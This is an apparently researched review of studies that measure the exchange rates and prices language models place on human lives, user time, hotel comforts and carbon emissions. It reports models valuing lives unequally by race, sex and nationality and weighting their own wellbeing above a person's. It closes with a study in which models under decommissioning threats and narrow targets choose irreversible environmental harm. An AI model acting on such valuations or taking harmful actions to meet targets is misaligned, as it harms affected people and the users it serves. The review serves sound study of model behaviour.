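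A shallow slope causes a bigger problem. When the slopes are equal, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. In the example, that is e^(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 5. If both slopes were 0.25, the rate would be e^(0.8 ÷ 0.25), or about 25, even though the model's scores for one dog and one goat would not change. A modest preference for dogs can therefore produce a very large exchange rate in a model that barely responds to the number of animals. Dividing by a shallow slope magnifies errors, as dividing by a small price weight does, but here the errors grow even faster because the quotient is an exponent.

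### Money and external harms in the rankings

Mazeika and colleagues' example outcomes include receiving $10, receiving $500,000, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike and the adoption of a national carbon tax in the United States. The carbon tax is the closest of these to a price on pollution, but the outcome doesn't specify a number of tonnes of emissions. Its score would also reflect everything else a model associates with the tax, including higher petrol prices and the politics of passing it.

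Mazeika and colleagues include species among the goods their method can compare and mention goats as a possible reference good, but they give no exchange rate for any animal.

The experiment on human lives also included sums of money among the options. According to the first author, they served as a reference scale to make the scores more precise, and nearly all of them ranked below the lives saved. At best, such a ranking gives a lower bound on the monetary value of a life.

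Even a precise figure would not be an implicit externality price as defined here, because the "you" in "You receive $500,000" presumably means the model, not a user, when the prompt is bare. The outcomes would have to describe a user's sacrifice, for example "Your user pays $40 more and the flight emits 40 kg less carbon dioxide." The ranking would then be built from much the same questions as a discrete choice experiment.

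Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous Substack writer, applied the method to newer models and compared groups of people with one another. The harm in both studies is thus mainly the death of strangers. Such deaths are external harms, so an exchange rate between two of them is the ratio of two externality prices. If a model treats ten deaths in one country as equal to one death in another, and its spending follows the same scores, it should pay ten times as much to prevent a death in the second country. The ratio alone doesn't determine whether the two prices are $10 and $1 or $10 million and $1 million.

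### Lives by nationality, religion and race

In the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o compared outcomes in which some number of people from a given country were saved from terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues report that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Of the 11 countries, Nigeria, Pakistan and India ranked highest, and the United Kingdom and the United States lowest. Arctotherium reads the paper's chart of these results as showing that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives. In a similar comparison by religion, the model valued about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life.

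A third experiment used quality-adjusted life years, a unit in which one year in full health counts as one. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave its own wellbeing more weight than that of a middle-class American. But the option said only "You", and a critic who tested the smaller GPT-4o mini found that a year for "you" scored much higher than a year for "you" described as an AI assistant. The model may not have interpreted "You" as an AI.

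These results come from older models. Five were proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2), and the rest were open-weight models from families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

In October 2025, Arctotherium published results for newer models and found that most of them valued the lives of white people, men and US immigration officers less than others'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. GPT-5 valued lives almost equally across racial groups, except for white lives, which it valued at about a twentieth of the others. The gaps between men and women were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two-thirds of a woman's, and GPT-5 Mini valued it at less than a quarter. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex.

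The replication shows that large exchange rates aren't unique to GPT-4o, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they measure the value models place on people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from bottom, although the two labels describe largely the same people. The scores seem to depend on the words' connotations. If the same is true of pollution, a model could price the same tonne differently depending on whether it is called "toxic emissions" or "exhaust gases".

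### What a logarithmic curve implies for a price

On a logarithmic curve, each extra unit adds less than the one before. With a slope of 0.5, going from 1 tonne of avoided emissions to 2 adds 0.35 to the score, while going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.005. The 101st tonne therefore counts for about a seventieth as much as the second.

Climate damage doesn't work like this at the scale of a purchase. A single flight is far too small to change how much harm the next tonne does, so avoiding 100 tonnes prevents about 100 times the damage of avoiding one. Suppose an assistant treats every dollar of user cost alike and would pay $100 to avoid 1 tonne. Suppose also that its logarithmic curve adds $100 for each tenfold increase in tonnes. The table compares it with an assistant that pays a constant $200 a tonne:

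| Tonnes avoided | Most the first assistant would pay | Per tonne | Total at a constant $200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 10 | $200 | $20 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $300 | $3 | $20,000 |

No single price per tonne describes the first assistant. Below a tenth of a tonne, the curve gives nonsensical values. The cleaner delivery in the earlier example saves 2 kg, or 0.002 tonnes, for which the formula gives about minus $170, as though avoiding the emissions were a loss. This happens because a logarithm falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so the curve can't assign a value to zero harm. A curve fitted to large quantities therefore can't price the few kilograms at stake in an ordinary purchase.

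The picture changes if money follows a logarithmic curve too, as it might when the outcomes are sums that "you" receive. Setting the two scores equal then gives:

dollars = k × tonnes^(slope for tonnes ÷ slope for dollars)

Here k is the value of the first tonne. If the two slopes are the same, the exponent is 1 and every tonne has the same price, even though both curves are logarithmic. If the slope for tonnes is half the slope for dollars, avoiding 100 times as many tonnes is worth only 10 times as much money. So a logarithmic curve for a harm doesn't by itself show that a model neglects large harms. Whether it does depends on the ratio of the slopes, which Mazeika and colleagues don't report for any harm measured against money.

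### Good news or a trade?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* questioned whether the models interpreted its prompt as offering a trade. The prompt describes two "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state is better. It doesn't mention that choosing one outcome prevents the other. A model could reasonably treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one.

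News also has implications beyond the outcome it reports. Hearing that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good news, because malaria is common there. Hearing the same about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is rare there and the news suggests it may be spreading. Someone could therefore prefer the first report without valuing Nigerian lives more. Environmental outcomes have the same problem, since "emissions fall by a million tonnes" could mean cleaner power stations or a recession.

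The first author replied that the comparison of two world states was deliberate and that the options weren't meant to exclude each other, but that the paper should have made this clearer. He also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply to the experiment, because people die of terminal illness everywhere. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues concede part of the point. They note that each model can assume its own starting state, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might give a low score to news of a cure. They report little distortion from this in practice.

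A related objection is that the phrase "willing to trade off" can suggest more than the experiment tested. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would apply its ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life when comparing charities or deciding how much risk a company may impose on its workers. The ratio comes from two curves fitted to scores estimated from one-letter answers, and each step adds error. One critic who reran the code found that receiving $600,000 sometimes scored higher than receiving $800,000. The first author attributed such reversals to noise and said that asking about every pair mostly removed them.

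His broader answer was that preferences about hypothetical events are worth studying in their own right. If someone professes hatred for people from some country, for example, others will worry even if that person hasn't assaulted anyone. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't show that the scores are prices, because a price has to predict what an assistant will give up. A later section covers whether the scores predict behaviour.

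### How far the rates moved

The most informative criticism came with an experiment. A critic kept the same groups and the same illness but spelled out what happened to the people who weren't saved. Instead of "600 Christians are saved" against "500 Muslims are saved", each option now stated who lived and who died. GPT-4o's exchange rates shrank:

| | Original wording | Deaths stated in both options |
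|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same while most of the disparity between them disappeared. The order may still matter for a study of bias, but a price is only an amount. An assistant that priced carbon at $600 a tonne under one wording and $170 under another would choose different flights depending on the wording.

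The same change of wording affected a choice between money and a life, which is the nearest thing in this debate to an externality price. In the critic's first test, GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of taking $30 for itself over saving one person from a terminal illness, and its explanation didn't acknowledge that the person would then die. With the deaths stated, it chose the life more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first. The $30 result was also unreliable. When the first author tried the original prompt, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time, and the critic's own repeats ranged from a majority for the money to about 90% for the life.

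The first author replied to the reframing that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the scores needn't match. He also agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function. His reply is consistent with the claim that the answers are orderly under each wording, but it means that one price can't be read off one ranking. A researcher would have to decide which wording resembles a real booking. A version that states what is lost under each option is the better candidate, because someone making a real choice gives up one option to get the other.

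Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes of wording, including translation into six languages, typing errors and different option labels, and the scores stayed highly correlated. But an exchange rate can change a lot even when scores across a list of outcomes remain highly correlated. The scores span roughly −3 to 3. If a new wording raised one good's curve by 0.5, the order of hundreds of outcomes would hardly change, but with slopes of 0.25, that good's exchange rate would be multiplied by e^(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or more than seven.

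### Answers without reasoning

*Utility Engineering* obtained all its exchange rates from models that had to answer with a single letter. During the same debate, the first author said that the rates come much closer to 1 when a model can reason before it answers. He compared the two sets of results to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in people, and said the experiment would go into the paper. The conference version doesn't include it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

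The remark matters for pricing because an assistant that compares flights usually works through the options before it books one, so a rate based on single-letter answers could be a poor guide to what it does. Reasoning might also affect the prices of other harms differently. When both sides of the trade are human lives, 1 is an obvious rate to choose, and a model that reasons before answering can easily recognise it. There is no such obvious rate for dollars against tonnes of carbon dioxide, so reasoning could move that price in either direction.

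## What is a user's time, money and comfort worth to a model?

In the most direct test so far, six language models valued an hour of a user's waiting at between €0.20 and €11.09. The studies in this section measure the value models put on the user's time, money and comfort, not on externalities. These values matter because the same carbon price can justify a delay of half a minute or half an hour per kilogram of emissions avoided, depending on the value a model puts on the user's time.

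### An hour in a waiting room

These prices come from the experiment by Cedro and colleagues, in which models accept or refuse rewards for a user's inconvenience. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. For the wait, the researchers also let the models reason before answering and tried the prompt in three other languages:

| Model | English | English, reasoning first | French | Dutch | Chinese |
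|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama | €0.96 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €1.51 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €10.50 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

The English prices alone differ by a factor of 55. Changing the language usually raised the prices. Cedro and colleagues doubt that the models were adjusting for local living costs, because the pattern doesn't match them. Llama was the steadiest model under every other change they tried, but in Chinese it turned down every offer up to €1,000.

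When the models reasoned before answering, all six prices fell. The models also refused free money less often. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o stopped refusing it, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude refused it much less. An assistant that reasons first would therefore make fewer mistakes but accept less money for the user's time.

Details about the user also affected the price, in ways that are hard to defend. Mixtral's price for a wait was €31.98 when the user was a family doctor, but only €2.10 for a lawyer and €5.70 for a hairdresser. Cedro and colleagues also found by accident that, in one case, changing a single space in the prompt changed Gemini's answer from yes to no, even at a temperature of zero.

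An hourly price also can't be multiplied to get the price of a longer wait, because some models accepted €1 for a ten-hour wait. A model's price for one kind of discomfort is a poor guide to its price for another. Mixtral's prices for extra walking and hunger came to only about €3 together, but it refused any sum for a painful shock.

### Whose hour it is

Newer models still disagree. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) repeated the waiting test with five of them, telling each model which of 193 countries the user was in. The user has arrived for an appointment and can get part of the fee back by waiting an hour in a room with snacks and a toilet. They have no other plans that day, so the wait should cause little inconvenience. The refunds offered ranged from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents.

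The average price for European users ranged from $6.30 (GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model) to $20.70 (Claude Haiku 4.5). For African users, it ranged from $1.10 (GLM-5.2) to $16.50 (Mistral Large 3). All five models gave European users the highest price. Four gave African users the lowest, while Mistral Large 3 gave South American users the lowest.

The $25 ceiling makes the higher figures unreliable. Under one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3 reached the ceiling in all 193 countries, so its true prices under that wording are unknown. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same for most countries. The prices from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were much steadier across wordings and closely followed average income, which accounted for about 80% or more of the variation between countries.

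That pattern has an economic argument behind it, since an hour of waiting can cost a user an hour of earnings. It also means an assistant would accept a smaller refund for making a poorer user wait. He and colleagues take no position on whether that is fair, but point out that valuing people's time differently could seem unfair.

GPT-4o's valuation of time rises less with income than people's does. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had the model play a driver, rather than assist one, and rank 13 routes that differed in toll, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. It valued travel time at $7.92 an hour on average, within the inflation-adjusted range of $6.02 to $10.56 that Calfee and colleagues found for people using the same routes in 2001. As the driver's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the model's value rose only from $6.74 to $8.77, which means it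 fell from 45% of the wage to 18%. EPA recommends valuing recreational travel time at a third of the wage.

The match with people looks weaker once the tolls change. Yan and colleagues updated the tolls to current levels, then scaled them up and down while leaving the travel times alone. Take a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business. Their fitted equation gives these values for an hour of her time:

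| Average toll per hour saved, across the routes | GPT-4o's value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $9.70 | about $11 |
| $29.10 | about $28 |
| $48.50 | about $43 |

GPT-4o's value of time rose about fourfold as the tolls rose fivefold. A model with a fixed value of time would have produced the same figure in every row, while one that ranked the routes identically however high the tolls were would have shown a fivefold rise. GPT-4o was much closer to the second case. Yan and colleagues note that people's values also rise with the prices on offer, so this effect is not unique to language models. It does mean that the estimate depends heavily on the range of tolls the experimenter chooses.

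### What models pay for comfort

Hotel rooms allow a comparison between models and people across several comforts at once. Reusens and colleagues took their room features from a study of hotel guests in Hong Kong by Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015). The features and five prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, make 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random into 240 choices. (HK$100 is about US$13.)

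They tested seven models and kept three. The other four were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Anthropic's Haiku. These smaller models tended to take the first room whatever it offered, made choices that barely depended on the features, or appeared to prefer higher prices.

This is what the remaining three would pay per night for each feature, averaged over both orders of the rooms, in Hong Kong dollars:

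| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free mini bar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Use of a smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

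The models valued the view at less than half of what people did, and free cancellation at three to twelve times as much. Adjusting the human figures for inflation raises them by about 18%, which barely changes the comparison. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a reference point and don't treat them as correct answers. That seems right, since an assistant booking for a stranger may have good reason to value flexibility more than the guests did.

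The value the models put on the club depended partly on how it was described. The prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and cutting those words roughly halved the club's value for all three models. Adding sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. If environmental features work the same way, a hotel could raise an assistant's apparent carbon price by writing more about its solar panels.

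Other changes of presentation had smaller or patchier effects:

- Swapping the two rooms changed Llama's value for the view from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365, while Gemini's stayed near HK$250.
- Across three paraphrases, Gemini's values moved least and Llama's most. Some of Llama's even turned negative.
- Quoting prices in US dollars left most values similar, although GPT-4o's value for the club rose noticeably.
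- A new random pairing of the rooms gave similar results for Gemini, apart from the value of a higher floor, and less similar ones for GPT-4o and Llama.
- Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made little difference on average, though Llama's values varied widely from run to run.

The models' choices also put a price on a room being listed first. Dividing each model's fitted preference for the first-listed room by its price weight gives roughly HK$660 to HK$960 for Llama, which is more than people would pay for the club, and about HK$100 to HK$150 for Gemini.

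Information about the user changed the values the most. When the prompt showed three past bookings in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the value of the club rose more than sixfold for Llama and about tenfold for Gemini. Three cheap bookings generally lowered the values. When the prompt said the user was a student on a tight budget, GPT-4o and Llama took the cheaper room in more than 95% of the choices, and both ended up with a negative value for a harbour view. These negative values probably arose because so few choices depended on anything except price, not because the models treated the view as a drawback.

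At the other extreme, when Gemini was given a business traveller with three expensive past bookings whose company was paying, it preferred the more expensive room *because* it cost more, so no willingness to pay could be calculated.

### How much the choice of model matters

The hotel study compared three models, which is too few to show whether size or maker predicts how freely a model spends. Kireyev tested 28 models, using 179 real New York hotels that cost between $45 and $1,650 a night. He excluded five models that nearly always chose the first hotel. Of the remaining 23, two hardly responded to price.

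Among the others, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to price, with a weight of −7.02 on the logarithm of price. Qwen3 30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was the least sensitive, at −0.40. If two hotels were tied and one raised its price by 10%, GPT-5.4 would choose the more expensive one about 34% of the time, and the Qwen model would choose it about 49% of the time.

Dollar values allow a fairer comparison than these raw weights. At a reference price of $250 a night, willingness to pay for one extra point on a ten-point guest review score ranged from $68 (Google's Gemma 2 9B) to $1,071 (Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini), a 16-fold spread (95% interval about 12 to 24). This range covers only the 20 models whose price and review weights were both clearly different from zero.

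Models from the same company also differed widely. The extra point was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano. A developer who switches from GPT-5.4 to Nano to save on running costs would get an assistant that values hotel quality almost five times as highly. Across identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393.

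Even $68 is high by human standards. Kireyev converted several published estimates to the same scale. Studies of how review scores affect hotel prices suggest that a point is worth about $2 to $22 to people, and estimates modeled from actual bookings range from zero to $61. The comparison is rough, because market prices also reflect supply and people search through many more than two hotels. Kireyev suggests that one reason for the gap is that an assistant, unlike a person, isn't spending its own money.

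The dollar figures depend on the prompt, though the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. Asking models to book for a "value-conscious" client raised the amount all six tested models would pay for quality. Gemma 2 9B's figure rose from $70 to $215. The phrase evidently suggested getting something good for the money rather than spending less. Letting models reason first lowered the figure in all five models tested this way, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147.

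Models also have brand preferences, which could be mistaken for an environmental premium if the greener hotel in an experiment belonged to a chain. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five major hotel chains to a comparable independent hotel, but only seven did once Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood.

### From euros to minutes per kilogram

A price for waiting lets us express a carbon price as a delay. Most of the models Kunkel and colleagues questioned put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide between €50 and €200, so €100 is a convenient round figure. At €100 a tonne, avoiding 1 kg is worth €0.10.

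GPT-4o priced an hour's wait at €5.32, which is 8.9 cents a minute. Dividing 10 cents by 8.9 cents gives 1.13 minutes, so it should accept a delay of up to 68 seconds to avoid a kilogram. In general:

minutes per kg = 0.06 × carbon price per tonne ÷ price of an hour's wait

Applying the same €100 to all six models in the waiting test, in English and without reasoning, gives:

| Model | Longest delay to avoid 1 kg | Longest delay to avoid 40 kg |
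|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Llama | 6 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 minutes 18 seconds | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1 minute 8 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 seconds | 22 minutes |

The last column uses the difference between the cleanest and the cheapest flight in the experiment by Arunasalam and colleagues. Every model has the same carbon price here, so all the variation comes from the price of time. A low price for the user's time therefore looks like strong concern for the climate. It would be a mistake to read Gemini's 20 hours that way, because they result from the very low price it puts on its user's time.

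The user's location has a similar effect. At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, GLM-5.2's prices imply a delay of about five and a half minutes per kilogram for an African user and just under one minute for a European. Every figure is proportional to the carbon price.

This calculation assumes that both prices would still apply if a model had to trade time directly against carbon, which nobody has tested. One price came from trading time against money, and the other from a question about money and carbon. Combining them works only if the model values a euro the same in both cases.

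Let c be the weight on a kilogram of carbon dioxide and t the weight on a minute of the user's time. Let m be the weight on a euro in the waiting test and n its weight in the carbon valuation. The carbon price per kilogram is c / n and the price of a minute is t / m, so the chained figure is:

(c / n) ÷ (t / m) = (c / t) × (m / n)

The model would actually accept a delay of c / t. If a euro counted twice as much in the waiting test as in the carbon valuation, the chained figure would be double that delay.

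m and n are likely to differ. In the waiting test, the user receives money as a reward, whereas a surcharge for a cleaner flight takes money away. The carbon figure is also only a stated price. The waiting price is unreliable here too, because it comes from a free afternoon in a comfortable room, while a late flight can mean a missed connection. Extrapolating an hourly price to 20 hours makes it even less reliable.

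A direct test would leave money out by offering the model two flights at the same fare, one of which emits 40 kg less but arrives later, and varying the delay until the model switches. If GPT-4o switched at around 45 minutes, that would be the first direct support for the chained figure. If it switched at 10 minutes, the chained figure would overstate the delay GPT-4o accepts on the user's behalf by a factor of 4.5.

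## What price do models put on carbon and other pollution?

When researchers ask for a figure, most models price a tonne of carbon dioxide at between €50 and €200. The amount a model would pay on a user's behalf is much less certain. The best evidence is a single experiment with models from 2024, and its surcharges were too high to detect a price in that range.

### Stated prices for carbon dioxide

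The stated prices come from Kunkel and colleagues, who questioned 17 proprietary and 14 open-weight models. They asked in German to compare the models with a long-running German survey of environmental attitudes. They told the models that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city, and to answer with a single number and no explanation. They excluded eight models as unreliable. Five failed simple factual questions, such as whether Paris is in Spain, and three gave answers that depended on the order of the options.

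In the simplest economic theory, a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost emitters as much as it costs society, because a charge equal to the damage makes them take all of it into account. When asked both what a tonne costs society and what it *should* cost, most models set the charge at or below the damage. If a model put the damage at €150 and the right charge at €100, for example, that charge would leave €50 of damage per tonne for everyone else to bear. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that the word "should" brings in other considerations, such as trade-offs within society.

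Most answers were below the €300 that the German Environment Agency uses. Eleven models gave prices under about €100, which is closer to the price of a European emissions permit.

Kunkel and colleagues group these questions under willingness to pay, although none of them involves anyone giving something up. A model can answer €150 just by repeating a published estimate, as it would recall a fact.

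### Nitrogen, phosphorus and very large numbers

The answers for nitrogen and phosphorus fit this explanation. Both are nutrients in fertiliser and sewage, and too much of either feeds algae that use up the oxygen in lakes and rivers. When Kunkel and colleagues asked the same two questions about them, the answers ranged from a few euros to thousands of euros with no clear pattern. The German agency's figures are about €107,000 for nitrogen and €93,000 for phosphorus.

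Carbon dioxide has a market price and many official estimates, so models trained on similar text have been trained on similar numbers. Much less text gives a price for a tonne of phosphorus. The question about nitrogen is also less precise, because the harm depends on the chemical form. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but nitrogen gas is harmless, while ammonia pollutes the air and nitrate pollutes groundwater. The agency's figure averages over air, soil and water, and each model may have priced a different pollutant. The models' closer agreement about carbon may come from similar training text rather than a shared view of how much pollution matters.

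Valuations of whole ecosystems were even less stable. Kunkel and colleagues report that one model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked how many billions or how many trillions it would invest. If a model answers "10" to both questions, its valuation jumps from €10 billion to €10 trillion. German may add to the confusion, since *Billionen* means trillions.

In the published questionnaire, these items are instead statements that preserving ecosystems deserves investments in the billions, or in the trillions. A model can agree with both without contradicting itself, so only the numerical version would show an inconsistency. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into any of the valuations. They suggest that the questions may have been badly posed, that models handle large numbers poorly, and that reliable data on the value of nature are scarce.

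A similar check would be easy to run for carbon. €100 a tonne is the same price as 10 cents a kilogram, so a model that values carbon consistently should give equivalent answers whether it is asked for a price per tonne or per kilogram.

### Do greener models state higher prices?

Models that express greener attitudes don't reliably put a higher price on pollution. Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the average German on both emotional concern and beliefs about the environment. Models with greener beliefs tended to recommend habits that would cut emissions more, with the largest cuts at 4 to 5 tonnes a year. But Kunkel and colleagues' willingness-to-pay index correlated only weakly with the other measures.

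Some of that weakness probably comes from the index, which covers every question in the category, including those about large sums, where the answers are erratic. It also includes the statement that ecosystems have a value measured by their economic benefits, which a committed environmentalist might well reject.

A questionnaire about attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring a price. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that every model it tested gave high ratings to environmental collaboration with suppliers and customers, and that Claude's scores were nearly perfect. A model doesn't have to give anything up to rate something highly, so a high rating is consistent with any carbon price. Kunkel and colleagues also tested whether models changed their answers when the user claimed to be, for example, a finance chief or a campaigner. Those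 tests covered only attitudes, so they don't show whether a model would give the finance chief a lower carbon price.

### Four flights to Los Angeles

The flight experiment by Arunasalam and colleagues comes closer to measuring an implicit price, because the cleaner option costs the user money. The model had to choose among four round trips, with unnamed airlines and identical dates, by replying with a single letter. Each option listed its emissions, but the request didn't mention the environment.

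In the main comparison the cleanest flight cost more than the cheapest one, so its fare was $420 or $440:

| Flight | Fare | Carbon dioxide | Compared with the $400 flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $400 | 450 kg | |
| Second | $419 | 450 kg | $19 more, nothing saved |
| Third | $429 | 435 kg | $29 more to save 15 kg, or about $1,930 a tonne |
| Cleanest, at the lower fare | $420 | 410 kg | $20 more to save 40 kg, or $500 a tonne |
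| Cleanest, at the higher fare | $440 | 410 kg | $40 more to save 40 kg, or $1,000 a tonne |

Only two of the four flights make sense for someone who cares only about money and carbon. The $419 flight costs more than the $400 flight and emits just as much. The $429 flight is not the best choice at any constant carbon price. If the cleanest flight costs $420, it is cheaper than the $429 flight and emits less.

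The $429 flight beats the $400 one only at a carbon price above about $1,930 a tonne. But the cleanest flight, at $440, costs $11 more than the $429 flight and saves another 25 kg, so it beats the $429 flight at any carbon price above $440 a tonne. At $2,000 a tonne, for example, fare and carbon together come to $1,300 for the cheapest flight, $1,299 for the $429 flight and $1,260 for the cleanest.

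Each of the six models answered 100 times in August and September 2024. They are now of historical interest:

| Chooser | Took the cleanest flight |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 50% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | at most 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% |
| 100 American crowdworkers | 28% |

A 50% rate may not be a switching point, so it doesn't establish that Llama 3.1 and Claude put a price of $500 or $1,000 a tonne on carbon. The prompt listed the cleanest flight first and the cheapest last, so a habit of answering A would have looked like concern for the climate. These models' multiple-choice answers changed substantially when Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options.

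The other reason is that some of the choices make no sense as a trade between money and carbon. Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both never took the cleanest flight, yet Arunasalam and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between their choices. Their choices would have been identical if both had always taken the $400 flight, so at least one of them must sometimes have chosen the $419 or $429 flight, and no constant carbon price can justify either.

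Some people did this too. Among the crowdworkers, 28% chose the cleanest flight and 44% chose a high-emission option, so at least 28% took the $419 or $429 flight. Some may have been careless, and others may have assumed that a more expensive airline was better. Their choices were also hypothetical, and Arunasalam and colleagues note that participants could probably guess the study was about ethics.

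Some of the willingness to pay may come from comparing percentages. Few people know whether 40 kg of carbon dioxide is a lot, but they can see that it is about 9% of this flight's emissions and that $20 is 5% of the fare. Paying 5% more for 9% less pollution sounds reasonable. A chooser who would pay 1% more for each 1% cut in emissions would pay $4 to avoid 4.5 kg, or about $890 a tonne, and would accept the $420 fare but not the $440 one. On a $100 journey that emits 10 kg, the same rule implies $10,000 a tonne. Such a chooser has no single carbon price, so the result for this flight wouldn't predict its choices on other trips.

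### What a refusal to pay shows

An assistant that always booked the $400 flight could still give climate damage as much weight as most official carbon values recommend. At €300 a tonne, 40 kg of carbon dioxide does €12 of damage. Spending $20 to prevent it would cost the user more than it saved everyone else, so an assistant that gave the damage its full weight would still book the $400 flight. Most of the stated prices would lead to the same choice, since at €50 to €200 a tonne the damage comes to €2 to €8.

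The next table shows what each surcharge would test. A euro is worth slightly more than a dollar, but the difference is too small to matter here.

| Surcharge to save 40 kg | Price per tonne | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $50 | bottom of the range most models stated |
| $8 | $200 | top of that range |
| $12 | $300 | near the German agency's figure |
| $20 | $500 | lower surcharge in the flight experiment |
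| $40 | $1,000 | higher surcharge in the flight experiment |

If a model refuses both surcharges in the experiment, we therefore learn only that its price is below a high limit. A $5 surcharge would have revealed more, because a model with a price of $300 a tonne would pay it and one with a price of zero would not.

Refusing to pay more for a cleaner flight can even be the greener decision if the money would cut more emissions elsewhere. European emissions permits sold for an average of about €73 a tonne in 2025, so $20 would buy the right to emit more than 200 kg. Leaving that right unused could prevent several times the emissions that the cleaner flight avoids. An assistant can't usually buy permits for a traveller instead, but a refusal at $500 a tonne still isn't evidence of indifference to emissions.

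*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which studied people rather than models, tested a much lower range of carbon prices. In one task, participants used a slider that stopped at $5 to name the smallest payment they would take instead of having the researchers buy a one-tonne carbon offset. Someone who valued the tonne at $100 would have had to answer $5, and would also have turned down both of the more expensive flights in the other test. Most proposed carbon prices fall between the ranges the two tests cover.

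### Choosing how to travel

Arunasalam and colleagues asked models and crowdworkers how to travel from New York to Boston. Every model chose the train, as did about 60% of the crowdworkers. Of the other crowdworkers, 21% of the total chose a plane, 15% a car and 4% a bus.

The models' answers don't imply a carbon price, even though they look greener than the people's, because the question gave no fares, travel times or emissions. The train is a conventional choice on this route because it runs from one city centre to the other. The bus would have been a strong option if the models had been minimising emissions or cost, but none of them ever suggested it.

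In a task like this the assistant only gives advice, so its effect on emissions depends on whether the user follows it. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested this in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* with 529 people choosing instant coffee or hotels. Every recommendation matched the person's stated preferences and came with an explanation written by a language model. Adding sustainability information alone to the explanation left choices essentially unchanged. People made the sustainable choice 69% of the time when the explanation framed the same information persuasively, and 67% when it said that other people choose sustainably.

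These results are about people and don't show what the model itself would pay. They do show that an assistant's wording can influence emissions, even if the user makes the final choice. A price inferred only from the assistant's own bookings would leave out that influence.

### Environmental choices under pressure

A business that deploys an assistant may also give it targets, and these can overwhelm any concern for the environment. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models operational decisions in which one option brought a near-term gain but did irreversible harm, for instance to an ecosystem. They raised the pressure in six steps, the first of which was neutral. In later steps, they made a single metric the only goal, threatened to decommission the model or told it to ignore side effects.

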